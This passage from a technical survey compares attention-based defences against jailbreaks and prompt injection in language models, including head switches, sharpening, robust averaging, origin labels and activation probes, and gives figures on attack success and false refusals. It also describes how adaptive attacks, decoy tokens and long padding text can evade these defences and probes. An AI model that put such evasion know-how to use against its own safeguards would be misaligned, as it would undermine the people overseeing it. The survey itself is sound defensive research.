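| OpenChat 3.5 7B | 56.8% | 8.4% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Vicuna 13B | 22.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
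| Gemma 3 27B | 14.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| Average | 28.8% | 3.4% | 0.9% | 4.0% |

The switch needed little data. Training it on 15 plain harmful requests and 15 harmless prompts, with no jailbreaks, took about a minute and gave an average of 3.6%. The models could already refuse, so training only had to adjust which heads were turned up or down.

The switch did little harm to ordinary ability. The average score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was 57.7% with and without it. The share of 500 ordinary prompts that the models answered helpfully fell from 99.1% to 97.7% with 30 training examples and to 96.8% with 120. False refusals on XSTest rose from 8.6% to 10.1% with 30 examples and to 13.0% with 120, so more training data made the models stricter with harmless prompts too. Even the smaller drop in helpful answers, with 30 examples, is about one request in 70, which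 is a lot for a busy service.

DDPO stopped almost as many attacks, but the models then answered only 91% of the ordinary prompts helpfully, and Llama's MMLU score fell from 53% to 43%. Ordinary retraining on the same 30 examples cut attack success to 3.9%, but the models then helped with only a quarter of the ordinary prompts, and four of the five did no better than guessing on MMLU. This is a weak baseline, because other researchers have retrained models for safety with much less damage. The settings used here probably didn't suit such a small training set.

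### Attacks optimised with the switch in place

Obidov and colleagues also ran GCG and PAIR directly against the protected models, which few designers of such defences have done. They used switches trained only on plain harmful and harmless prompts. The table compares the success rates of these adaptive attacks with those of static ones, each measured on 235 prompts.

| Model | GCG, no defence | GCG, static | GCG, adaptive | PAIR, no defence | PAIR, static | PAIR, adaptive |
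|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4% | 2.1% | 1.7% | 28.5% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 41.7% | 7.2% | 28.5% | 62.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |
| OpenChat 3.5 7B | 64.7% | 5.5% | 12.3% | 69.8% | 10.6% | 24.7% |
| Vicuna 13B | 28.1% | 4.7% | 9.8% | 52.8% | 0.9% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 8.5% | 2.6% | 3.0% | 42.1% | 2.6% | 10.6% |

Adapting the attack to the switch nearly tripled its average success rate, from 5.3% to 14.8%, which is still well below the 40.8% without a defence. Some models lost much more protection than the average. Against PAIR on Llama 3.1, the switch seemed to stop nearly all attacks in the static test. In the adaptive test, the success rate was 21.7% with the switch and 28.5% without it, a difference small enough to be chance.

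The good results against GCG are also weak evidence for the defence, because GCG succeeded on only 9.4% of requests even against the undefended Llama 3.1, where simply asking succeeded on 5.5%. The attack also targeted only the model's answer. Where a head's score is far from zero, tanh is nearly flat and passes on almost no gradient. As with SafeRI's gate, that may stop GCG but not an attacker who targets the scores directly.

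### Moving heads towards a refusal

Arai, Shibahara and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Defense in LLM via Attention Head Analysis and Selective Intervention*, take their correction from pairs of prompts. Each pair consists of a harmful prompt that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. They compare the activations to find the heads that influence the outcome, then interpolate those heads' activations between the two cases. In its simplest form, interpolation is

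o′ = (1 − t)·o_jailbreak + t·o_refused

Interpolation with t = 0 gives the head's output under the jailbreak, and t = 1 gives its output when the model refuses. If these outputs are (0, 3) and (2, 1), t = 0.5 gives (1, 2). AttentionSwitch could not produce this result because it scales the head's output, and every multiple of (0, 3) has a first entry of zero. Interpolation can therefore restore a signal that a jailbreak has removed from a head, which scaling can't do.

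The method needs no training. On Llama 2 7B, it reduced the average success rate of attacks including GCG and AutoDAN from 39.3% to 1.1%. An earlier Japanese paper by the same group, *LLMのアテンションヘッドに着目したジェイルブレイク攻撃の分析と防御手法の提案*, had found that a few percent of the heads contribute heavily to harmful output. The defence in that paper reduced the attack success rate to 2% or 3% and lowered performance by at most 3%.

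A service that receives a new jailbreak doesn't have the plain version of the same request, so it has to take the refused activations from pairs collected beforehand. How well those pairs fit an unfamiliar attack matters more here than for AttentionSwitch, which computes its correction from the prompt it receives.

### Repairing one known weakness

*ASGuard* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) addresses a single weakness. Many models refuse a harmful request in the present tense but answer it when it is reworded in the past tense, as if it were a question about history. Park and colleagues traced which connections inside the model influence its answers, both when this rewording succeeded and when it failed, and picked out the heads that mattered only when it succeeded. Switching these heads off in Llama 3.1 8B reduced the attack's success rate from 42% to 29%, whereas switching off random heads changed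 it by only a point or two.

They next trained a fixed factor for each of the 128 numbers in a selected head's output, which lowered the rate for Llama further, to 13%. Because the factors don't depend on the prompt, a developer can multiply them into the model's weights, after which they add no computation. However, they also act on every harmless prompt. In Gemma 2 9B, the MMLU score fell from 72% to 50%.

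Park and colleagues therefore hold the factors fixed while retraining the model to refuse, then remove them. The aim is to make the model learn to refuse without relying on the weak heads. The finished model contains no switch or detector.

| Model | Past-tense attack, before | Past-tense attack, after | False refusals, before | False refusals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 8% | 28.9% | 66.8% |
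| Qwen2.5 7B | 51% | 8% | 12.9% | 70.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38% | 19% | 70.5% | 88.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 28% | 9% | 43.5% | 69.2% |

The false refusals come from OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. MMLU scores stayed the same, so the models kept their knowledge. But Qwen's false refusal rate rose more than fivefold, which makes it hard to accept the paper's claim that ASGuard keeps over-refusal to a minimum. Part of the protection against past-tense requests may come from refusing more requests in general.

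The Llama model trained only on past-tense attacks also became more resistant to other jailbreak methods. GCG's success rate fell from 15% to 1%, and LogiBreak's fell from 30% to 15%. In the tests by Obidov and colleagues, ASGuard trained on the 30 mixed examples was much less effective, with attack success still averaging 20.5%. Park and colleagues had designed it for a single weakness linked to an identifiable set of heads, and a mixture of attacks may not have such a set. When Obidov and colleagues selected heads with ASGuard's procedure but applied their own query-dependent factors, attack success was only 5.3%, so ASGuard's choice of heads was apparently not the main problem.

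### Does safety rest on too few heads?

All these methods rely on the finding that some heads matter far more for safety than others, but this could also make models easier to attack. Zhou and colleagues raised the attack success rate on Llama 2 7B from 4% to 64% by disabling a single head, which changed about 0.006% of the weights. Someone who can only send prompts can't disable a head, but a jailbreak can weaken its signal, and it has less to weaken when a refusal depends on fewer heads.

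*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* proposes spreading the work. Its method, attention head dropout, retrains the model on 256 harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, with the model's own earlier answers as targets. While the model trains on a harmful instruction, the method randomly switches off half the heads in every layer and doubles the output of the rest. On harmless instructions all heads stay on. The total loss is

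L = 0.2·L_harmful(half the heads off) + 0.8·L_harmless(all heads on)

If a refusal needed eight particular heads at once, all eight would be on in only about one training pass in 256. In the other passes the model would fail to refuse, and training would adjust other heads to produce the refusal. After training, the model should be able to refuse with many different subsets of its heads.

The experiments used four attacks, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. One of them is named Adaptive, which refers to adapting to the model and not to this defence. The share of harmful answers changed as follows:

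| Model | AutoDAN-GA | AutoDAN-HGA | SI-GCG | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 38% → 0.7% | 71% → 0% | 80% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% → 0% | 100% → 1.3% | 74% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Qwen 7B | 100% → 0% | 100% → 2% | 81% → 0% | 100% → 2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% → 0.7% | 100% → 21% | 75% → 8% | 100% → 4% |

These attacks were far stronger against undefended models than the attacks in the AttentionSwitch tests. Retraining lowered MMLU scores by at most 1.2 points. The rate of false refusals on OR-Bench-Hard stayed about the same, but it was already high, at 79% for Llama 2 and 63% for Llama 3. When the researchers switched off the most important heads one after another, harmful answers increased much more slowly than before retraining.

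The main results compare each retrained model with the original, not with a model retrained the same way without dropout, so some of the improvement may come from the extra safety training. The slower decline as heads are removed is better evidence that the dropout helps. The main text also doesn't state whether the attacks were run afresh against the retrained models, which matters as much here as it did for AttentionSwitch.

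AttentionSwitch is less exposed to the objection than its description as sparse suggests, because it adjusts a fifth of all heads. In its own tests, adjusting more heads also worked better, up to a point. With 30 training examples, attack success averaged 22.5% when the switch used 1% of the heads, 3.4% at 20% and 7.7% when it used all of them. The worse results beyond 20% may have to do with the small training set, since with 120 examples the switch did best at 30% of the heads and let through only 3.3% of attacks when it used them all. The random noise in the selection may also help, because it makes the switch train with slightly different sets of heads, somewhat as dropout does, though the last stage uses a fixed set. Three separate training runs chose largely the same heads, with any two runs sharing 71% to 79% of them, compared with 20% by chance.

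A switch can only rescale what the heads of the frozen model already contribute. If the model's tendency to refuse comes from a few heads, a switch that covers 205 heads may still depend mostly on those few. Head dropout changes how this tendency is distributed across heads, so the two methods could complement each other, with dropout applied first and a switch learned afterwards. Obidov and colleagues tested only standard models, and it is unclear how much a switch would add to a model that already refuses nearly everything in these tests.

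An attacker who has the weights can remove AttentionSwitch as easily as most merged branches, by setting every α to 1. Head dropout leaves no separate part to remove, so the attacker would have to disable many more heads or retrain the model. This difference matters little for a service that keeps its weights private, where the switch is more practical because an operator can add it in minutes and take it out again if the model refuses too much.

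## Changing attention weights without a detector

AttentionSwitch multiplies a head's output by a factor that depends on some information about the prompt. Other designs change how a head divides its attention among the tokens, or how it averages the values it collects. They don't classify prompts as harmful or harmless, so they have no alarm threshold to set and no detector for an attacker to fool. Most of them rely on the model's own safety training to produce a refusal once the harmful request gets enough attention.

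### How attention slips away from a request

Any text around a harmful request dilutes the attention that the request gets. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured how much. They divided each jailbreak into the harmful request and the text that the attacker had put around it. For each head, they added up the attention weights that the last token of the prompt gives to the request, and compared the sum with the sum for the same request on its own:

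attention rate = p(request inside the jailbreak) / p(request alone)

A rate of 0.3 means that the request gets 30% of the attention it would get without the attacker's text.

They ran GCG on 100 harmful requests against four models: Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. In Gemma, the median rate fell from about 0.8 at the start of the attack to about 0.3 at the end. The string that GCG appended had 60 tokens throughout, so its length can explain only the initial drop from 1 to 0.8. The rest came from the tokens the attack selected. The rate also fell clearly in the other three models.

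Most other attacks don't move so visibly from failure to success, so Hu and colleagues started with finished jailbreaks of two other kinds and replaced varying shares of the attacker's text with the letter x. The more of the original text they left in, the more often the attack worked and the less attention the request received. This pattern may have a partly trivial cause, since a row of x's probably attracts less attention than real sentences do, regardless of their content.

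Two older defences also restore attention to the request. SmoothLLM makes random changes to several copies of a prompt and combines the answers, and Token Highlighter shrinks the vectors of the tokens that contribute most to the jailbreak. At stronger settings, both stopped more attacks and restored more of the lost attention. None of these observations proves that the loss of attention causes the jailbreak. Proving that would require changing the attention directly.

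### Sharpening the softmax

Attention Sharpening, the remedy that Hu and colleagues propose, divides every attention score by a temperature T before the softmax. While the model writes its answer, the weight on token i of the prompt becomes

a′ᵢ = A · exp(sᵢ/T) / Σ exp(sⱼ/T)

Here sᵢ is the head's ordinary score for the token, the sum runs over the prompt, and A is the total attention the prompt received before the change. Multiplying by A preserves how attention is divided between the prompt and the answer written so far. Setting the temperature T to 1 leaves the weights unchanged. Lowering it widens the gaps between scores, which shifts attention from the other prompt tokens to the highest-scoring ones.

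Suppose that the harmful word in a request scores 3 and that 50 filler tokens score 1 each. The harmful word scores far higher than any other token but gets only 13% of the attention, because the 50 small shares add up. At a temperature of 0.5, the scores become 6 and 2, and the harmful word gets 52%. Now suppose that the attacker's text also includes one token that scores 3.5, a decoy:

| | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.2 |
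|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful word, no decoy | 13% | 52% | 99.8% |
| Harmful word, with decoy | 11% | 22% | 8% |
| Decoy | 18% | 59% | 92% |

At T = 0.5, the decoy cuts the harmful word's share of attention from 52% to 22%. That is still twice what the word would get without sharpening, because the filler loses even more. At T = 0.2, the decoy gets nearly all the attention, and the harmful word gets less than it would with no defence. Strong sharpening therefore helps only when the right token scores highest.

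Hu and colleagues argue that sharpening can also work when attention concentrates on the attacker's text. The model may then attend too little to the request to give a useful harmful answer. A lower attack success rate therefore doesn't show that the model's attention has returned to the request.

They tested the defence on jailbreaks, generated by four methods, that had already succeeded against the undefended models, so every attack success rate starts at 100%. To measure how much the defence worsened ordinary answers, they had GPT-4 compare the models' answers to 805 ordinary prompts with those of text-davinci-003, an old OpenAI model. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the tested model won.

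| Model | Attack success with sharpening | Win rate, no defence | Win rate with sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 75% | 79.5% | 78.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% | 79.1% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 86.8% | 84.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28% | 87.1% | 84.4% |
| Average | 51% | 83.2% | 80.7% |

Sharpening stopped about half the attacks and made ordinary answers slightly worse. Token Highlighter did about as well on average, with 48% attack success and a win rate of 82.9%, but it has to compute gradients for each prompt. SmoothLLM lowered attack success to 29% but also lowered the win rate to 66%. Sharpening's main advantage is that it adds no computation or memory use. Hu and colleagues did not measure false refusals, and a win rate on ordinary prompts is weak evidence of how a model handles harmless questions that sound dangerous.

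Hu and colleagues also ran GCG directly against models with sharpening switched on. Without the defence, GCG succeeded on 42% of requests on average, compared with 34% at T = 0.4 and 23% at T = 0.2. At the milder setting, the attack kept four fifths of its success rate, though they describe the results as strong robustness. The lower average at T = 0.2 comes largely from Qwen, where the rate fell from 63% to 11%. In Llama it fell only from 11% to 9%.

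Even the result for Qwen may overstate how well the defence works. At a low temperature, softmax puts nearly all the weight on one token, so a small change in the scores hardly changes the weights. GCG may therefore fail because it lacks a useful gradient, as it can against an on-off gate. An attacker who understood the formula could instead look for decoys that score higher than the request. Hu and colleagues did not test this attack separately.

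### A robust average of the values

Sharpening changes the attention weights and leaves the averaging of the values as it was. Hou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ProTransformer*, had earlier taken the opposite approach. They noticed that the ordinary output of a head, the weighted mean of its value vectors, is also the solution to a problem from statistics. It is the vector z that minimises

Σ aⱼ ‖vⱼ − z‖²

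where aⱼ is the attention weight on token j and vⱼ is its value vector. Setting the derivative to zero gives Σ aⱼ(z − vⱼ) = 0, and because the weights sum to 1, z = Σ aⱼvⱼ.

The square makes this mean sensitive to outliers, much as one billionaire can raise the average wealth of a whole village. Statisticians have long used gentler penalties for such cases. The one that Hou and colleagues use for jailbreaks, the Huber penalty, grows with the square of the distance up to a limit δ and only in proportion to the distance beyond it. No direct formula gives the solution, so the method starts from the ordinary mean and repeatedly computes

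z_new = Σ aⱼwⱼvⱼ / Σ aⱼwⱼ, with wⱼ = min(1, δ/‖vⱼ − z‖)

Values within δ of the current estimate keep their full weight, and more distant ones lose weight.

For example, suppose three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 12 and attention weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Their ordinary weighted mean is 3.6. With δ = 1, the robust estimate is 2.20 after the first round, 1.83 after the second and 1.75 after the third, where it stays. The mean without the third token would be 1.5, so the robust version removes most of the outlier's effect.

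Hou and colleagues prove that no round can increase the total penalty, and they found three rounds sufficient. The method requires no training and fits into any existing transformer, but it slows the model down. On BERT, a small model for classifying text, three rounds increased the running time from 6.1 to 14.3 milliseconds.

In the jailbreak test, GCG prompts developed against an ordinary Vicuna model were tried on the version with robust averaging. Attack success fell from 91.8% to 1.8% with δ = 0.1, the strictest setting, to 21.8% with δ = 0.3, and to 70.0% with δ = 1. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained none of a list of refusal phrases, so with δ = 0.1 the model was nearly always refusing and not just writing nonsense.

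Hou and colleagues don't report whether that model also refused harmless prompts or answered them worse. It may have, because in their tests with LLaMA, a related model, a penalty purely proportional to distance badly reduced accuracy on unaltered text. They chose the Huber penalty for large models to avoid this problem, but a very small δ brings it back by making the Huber penalty almost purely proportional too.

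An appendix to the paper covers attacks that GCG developed with robust averaging in place. After 20 attack queries, these succeeded 78.6% of the time with δ = 0.3, compared with 87.4% for the ordinary model. Transferred prompts succeeded about 22% of the time at the same δ. Robust averaging lowered the success of the adaptive attacks by an average of 10.4 points across different numbers of queries, using the best δ for each number. The comparison doesn't include δ = 0.1, the setting behind the headline result.

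Robust averages work when the bad values are a minority. The method helped more against attacks on images, where the attacker has to work within tight limits. On CIFAR-10 pictures with changes of up to 4 steps out of 255, it raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 2% to 48%, although the same setting lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 98.7% to 90.8%. Someone writing a jailbreak has no such limits. If the values 1 and 2 in the example came from the attacker's text and 12 from the harmful request, the robust average would discard the request and keep the attack.

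### Pointing attention at the request

Sharpening treats the token with the highest score as the most important, and robust averaging treats outliers as the least important. An attacker can make both assumptions wrong. *DETAM* (Li, Jiang and Wei, 2025) avoids this problem by first finding the tokens that express what the user wants. It uses an extra prompt to warn the model that the user may be hiding their real aim, and to ask it to state that aim in 20 tokens without answering the request. It then increases the attention on the matching words in the original prompt.

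It does this only in selected heads. For each head, Li and colleagues computed

S = (A_request − A_attack) / A_request

where A_request is the average attention on a token of the request and A_attack the average on a token of the attacker's text. A head that gives them 0.02 and 0.03 has an S of −0.5. They averaged S over jailbreaks that the model had refused and over jailbreaks that had worked, and selected heads in which the two averages differed by more than a threshold.

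In these heads, DETAM amplifies the request's tokens by a factor of 5, and the softmax then reduces the rest. If the factor multiplies the weight of the harmful word in the earlier example, the word's share rises from 11% to 37% and the decoy's falls from 18% to 12%. As in MoGU, the change applies only to the first five tokens of the answer.

DETAM cut the average success rate of five attacks from 46.0% to 1.2% on Llama 2 7B and from 81.8% to 4.0% on Vicuna 13B. These figures count any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, but using GPT-4o as the judge gave similar results. DETAM was less effective on 200 prompts that imitate the tricks of real users, where the success rate fell from 18.5% to 10% on Llama 2 and from 76.5% to 26.5% on Vicuna.

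In targeted attention modification, the choice of heads seems to matter less than the name suggests. When Li and colleagues tried the heads they had selected in Llama 2 on Llama 3 8B, one attack's success rate fell from 96% to 4%. With randomly selected heads, it still fell to 22%. Most of the effect apparently came from emphasising the request, whichever heads were used. This is also fairly good evidence that attention to the request influences whether a model refuses, since the intervention adds no safety instruction.

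DETAM seriously worsened false refusals on XSTest, where Llama 2's refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 32% to 66.4%. DETAM probably gives more weight to the alarming words in these prompts and less to the context that makes them harmless. The effect isn't uniform, however, since the refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard fell from 92% to 86%. Li and colleagues rank DETAM ahead of two other defences on both collections, but this reflects how often those two refuse more than it reflects any strength of DETAM.

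The extra prompt doubles the running time, although a small model trained to do the same job could do it with less computation. The prompt also gives attackers a new target, because the model has to read the jailbreak to work out the user's aim. If the jailbreak leads the model to name a harmless aim, DETAM will direct attention to the wrong words. Li and colleagues report no attack of this kind, nor any other attack by someone who knew of the defence.

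### Labelling tokens by origin

Nobody has to guess where a piece of text came from. The software around a language model knows which words the operator wrote, which ones the user typed and which ones came from a web page. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, pass this information into the attention mechanism. Their Provenance-Aware Transformer gives each token one of four labels, called rings:

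- **Ring 0:** the operator's instructions
- **Ring 1:** the model's own earlier output
- **Ring 2:** the user's input and other permitted text
- **Ring 3:** untrusted outside material

The model learns a vector for each ring and adds it, multiplied by a learned scale, to the first vector of every token. A second addition has a much larger effect. When token i computes its attention score for token j, the design adds a number that depends only on their rings:

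score = q·k / √d + B(rᵢ, rⱼ)

B is a table of 16 learned numbers that all heads and layers share. At the start of the main training stage, 14 of them are zero. The other two start as large negative numbers and apply when a token from the user or from the model's own answer attends to Ring 3. Zhang and colleagues suppress both routes because the user's tokens could otherwise absorb an injected instruction and pass it on to the answer.

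If an injected word scores 3 and a word of the user's request scores 1, the injected word gets 88% of the attention between the two. Adding a bias of −5 to the injected word lowers its score to −2 and its share to 5%. Zhang and colleagues do not report the bias they used.

Adding such a table to a finished model disturbs it, so the model needs retraining in two stages. The first uses 105,000 examples of conversation, school mathematics, exam questions and programming, all with ring labels. The second uses about 60,000 examples, 24,000 of which contain an injected instruction that the model must ignore.

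Zhang and colleagues tested four models on four collections of injections, one similar to the training data and three unfamiliar. They also trained each model on the same data without the ring components to show how much the architecture itself contributes. The table gives the share of injections that worked in PI-Attack, the largest unfamiliar collection. It also gives a win rate, which is how often Claude Sonnet 5, as judge, preferred the retrained model's answers to the original model's on ordinary prompts, corrected for length. A win rate of 50% means the two models were equally good.

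| Model | Injections, original | Injections, training only | Injections, full design | Win rate, training only | Win rate, full design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 360M | 33.8% | 13.9% | 0.05% | 57.1% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.3% | 2.3% | 0.03% | 58.1% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.8% | 3.7% | 0% | 60.7% | 60.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.6% | 17.8% | 0.03% | 28.0% | 42.7% |

On the other two unfamiliar collections, no injection worked against the full design. The percentages for one of them suggest that it contains only 58 injections, so zero successes there would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 5%. The quality of ordinary answers held steady except in Mistral, where the training alone reduced it even more.

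Zhang and colleagues write that they compared the design with ten other defences, but their results list eleven, plus their own training-only version. All used Llama 3 8B. SecAlign, which retrains the model to prefer the legitimate instruction, let through no injections in two of the unfamiliar collections and 6.9% in the third. The best detectors missed between 0% and 8%. The comparison puts detectors at a disadvantage because it counts every injection they miss as a successful attack, even if the model would have ignored it. Meta's PromptGuard therefore has a 53.8% attack success rate on PI-Attack, although the model with no defence obeyed only 21.3% of the injections.

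### What the bias contributes

When Zhang and colleagues set all 16 numbers in the table to zero in the finished Llama model, 77.8% of the PI-Attack injections worked, far more than on the original model. The bias had blocked almost all attention to injected text during training, so there was little pressure on the rest of the model to learn to ignore it. Leaving out the first training stage hardly affected security, but it lowered Llama's win rate from 48.8% to 28.7%.

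The ablation exaggerates how much better the architecture is than training alone, since training alone had already reduced successful injections to 2.3%. It does show that origin labels aren't enough by themselves, because with the bias at zero the model obeyed the injections even though the tokens still carried their ring vectors. The forum post *Transformer Architecture Choice for Resisting Prompt Injection and Jail-Breaking Attacks* had proposed a similar label, one extra number per token that marks it as prompt, input or output. It warned that a label makes the origin available to every layer but can't ensure that the model never obeys the input. Its most ambitious proposal was to process trusted and untrusted text with separate weights and attention heads. The post also argued that even 99.99% reliability may be too little for security, because attackers search for the remaining 0.01%.

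Zhang and colleagues also ran two white-box attacks directly against the defended Llama 3 8B, for 2,000 steps each. GCG succeeded 1.4% of the time, compared with 50.7% against the original model and 3.2% against the training-only version. The paper's figures for NeuExe are inconsistent. Its results table lists 1.6% for the full defence, 48.4% for the original model and 19.7% for the training-only version, while its text gives 0.9% for the full defence and 47.8% for the original.

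These adaptive results are better than those for sharpening or robust averaging because the attacker controls the wording of the injected text but not its label. Zhang and colleagues also claim that the attacker has no useful gradient left. This is true of the label, but the bias is a finite number added to a score that still depends on the words, so a token whose key matches the queries well enough could partly offset the bias. Both attacks also searched for a single text that would work across many prompts, which is harder than tailoring one to each prompt.

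### What the labels have to know

In the training examples, Zhang and colleagues placed each injected instruction inside a longer text, labelling the instruction Ring 3 and the surrounding text Ring 2. The labels therefore marked exactly which words the model should ignore. But an application that fetches a web page can identify only the whole page as coming from outside, not the injected words within it.

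If the application labels the entire web page of book reviews Ring 3, the bias suppresses the reviews along with the hidden line that recommends a bookshop, and the model has little left to summarise. If it labels the page Ring 2, the hidden line gets through. Labelling only the line requires somebody to find it first, which is the detection problem that the design was supposed to avoid. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the design suppresses legitimate Ring 3 text just as strongly, and they suggest finer rings, or milder suppression combined with a detector. Their test of ordinary answers doesn't measure how well a model can use a document labelled Ring 3.

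The design suits applications where outside text should have almost no influence, or where the operator can sort sources into trusted and untrusted beforehand. In those cases it has an advantage over defences that rely on wording, because rewriting an injection doesn't change its source.

### Why a direct request gets through

Zhang and colleagues also report that the success rate of jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, a public collection, fell to zero for all three models, from 8.4% for Llama, 37.3% for Qwen and 41.0% for Mistral. However, they had placed the jailbreaks in Ring 3 and a harmless task in the other rings. The models ignored the jailbreaks as they would have ignored any other text in Ring 3, harmful or not.

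A jailbreak that a user types into the chat window is Ring 2 text. The bias for Ring 2 starts at zero and is meant to stay close to it, because a model that ignored its user would be useless. The model therefore attends fully to the jailbreak, and its only defence is its ordinary safety training. The origin of a text can settle whether its author has the authority to instruct the model, which is the problem in prompt injection. The user who writes a jailbreak has that authority, and the request is unacceptable because of its content.

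The rings could in principle help when a user tries to get around the operator's rules, like the reader who asked the detective-novel chatbot for an inspector's memoirs. Ring 0 ranks above Ring 2, and training is supposed to teach the model that the operator's instructions always take priority. But the bias table doesn't enforce this ranking, so the model can apply it only if it recognises that the memoirs would reveal the murderer. Zhang and colleagues report no test of such a conflict.

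## Attention probes and guard heads that read a model as it runs

Unlike origin labels, probes classify a request by its content. Reading one token is easy, but combining the readings from thousands of tokens into one decision is harder, and most recent probe designs differ in how they do this.

### How an attention probe works

The simplest probe gives each token a score and averages the scores. An attention probe takes a weighted average instead, and it learns which tokens should count most. For a prompt whose tokens have the activations y₁ to yₙ, it computes

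f = Σ aⱼ(v·yⱼ), with aⱼ = exp(q·yⱼ) / Σ exp(q·yₖ)

The vectors q and v are learned. The query q scores each token for importance, softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to 1, and v scores each token for harm. The weighted sum of the harm scores is f. Adding a learned constant to f and applying the sigmoid gives the probability that the prompt is harmful. Applying v to the weighted average of the activations gives the same f, so the probe is a linear classifier on that average.

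In this example, each activation has two numbers, q is (1, 0), v is (0, 2) and the constant is zero:

| Token | Activation | Importance, q·y | Weight | Harm, v·y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, −1) | 0 | 4.2% | −2 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 1 | 11.4% | −2 |
| 3 | (3, 2) | 3 | 84.4% | 4 |

The weighted sum is 3.06, and the probability of harm is 96%. A plain average of the harm scores is zero, which gives 50%.

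The probe uses the same query for every token, unlike a head in the model, so each token needs only one importance score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a probe can update its result token by token without a cache of earlier keys and values, because it only has to keep running totals for the numerator and denominator of the fraction. The paper's probe passes the activations through a small neural network and then through ten heads, each with its own q and v.

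### Short passages in long prompts

An attacker can hide a harmful passage from a probe that averages token scores by adding ordinary text. Suppose a prompt contains a harmful passage of 20 tokens with a harm score of 5 each, and all other tokens score −1. The average is 0.2 in a 100-token prompt, just on the harmful side of zero, but −0.88 in a 1,000-token prompt.

Diluting an attention probe's signal takes more ordinary text. If each harmful token's importance score is 6 points higher than an ordinary token's, it gets about 400 times the weight. The 20 harmful tokens then have 89% of the weight in a 1,000-token prompt, but less than 1% in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, which current models can accept. Enough ordinary text will dilute any fixed score advantage, as it does in the model's own attention heads.

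Kramár and colleagues propose a probe called MultiMax, which takes the highest harm score in each head and adds up the results:

f = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

In the example, the maximum is 5 no matter how much text surrounds the passage. But each additional token adds another chance of a false alarm. If one ordinary token in a million had a misleadingly high score, and these errors were independent, a single head would wrongly flag 0.1% of 1,000-token prompts and 59% of 900,000-token prompts.

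Their compromise is a rolling attention probe. It slides a ten-token window along the prompt, computes the attention-weighted average of the token scores in each window and uses the highest average. A stray high score on one token then has less effect, unless that token also gets most of the weight in its window.

### The probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested these designs on the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes had to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, which often resemble legitimate questions from programmers and security staff. About 3,200 training examples, none of them long, were enough. The test included attacks inserted into huge codebases, as well as ordinary coding requests that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

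They trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation prompts. They used the same prompts to set the thresholds, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. For comparison, they asked Gemini models to judge those prompts as text.

| Detector | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
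|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| MultiMax probe | 7.8% | 0.4% | 5.2% | 44.8% |
| Rolling attention probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a guard model | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

Both kinds of averaging failed on long attacks, as expected. MultiMax caught nearly all of them but flagged almost 8% of ordinary long prompts, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82%. The rolling probe did reasonably well both at catching attacks and at avoiding false alarms, so Kramár and colleagues chose it for further experiments. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but required 22 times the resources, because the activations no longer fitted into memory. The ordinary attention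 probe was among the best designs on public datasets where the training and test prompts were alike, so its weakness seems to come from the change in length between training and test prompts.

The last column comes from a test the paper calls "adaptive red teaming". In the original version, a language model rewrote a harmful request up to ten times, with feedback after each attempt on whether it had got past the detector and obtained a harmful answer. Ten rounds with feedback succeeded no more often than ten independent first attempts would have, so Kramár and colleagues cut the test to a single rewrite of each request as a story, using instructions improved by an automatic search. Even this simple attack got past the rolling probe 42% of the time, twice as often as it got past Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive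 attacks.

Gemini 2.5 Flash also had a lower weighted error over the whole test, 2.0% compared with 2.6% for the rolling probe. According to the paper's text, one variant of the probe outperformed all the language models, but in its main results both Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro have a lower error than any probe. The probe, however, costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. When it decided the clear cases and passed about 8% of prompts to Flash, the error was lower than for either alone, though the margins of uncertainty are wide.

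Google has since added probes against misuse to public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed this deployment, but don't specify which probe design it uses.

### Anthropic's linear probe and the guard behind it

The production system that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude uses a linear probe without attention. It reads all layers of the model and follows the answer as the model writes it. Softmax appears only in the training, where it solves a problem with the labels. Each label applies to a whole conversation, although the harm may begin late. If training treated every token of a harmful conversation as harmful, the probe would learn to flag innocent openings. The training loss at position t therefore gets the weight

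w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ exp(z_s/τ)

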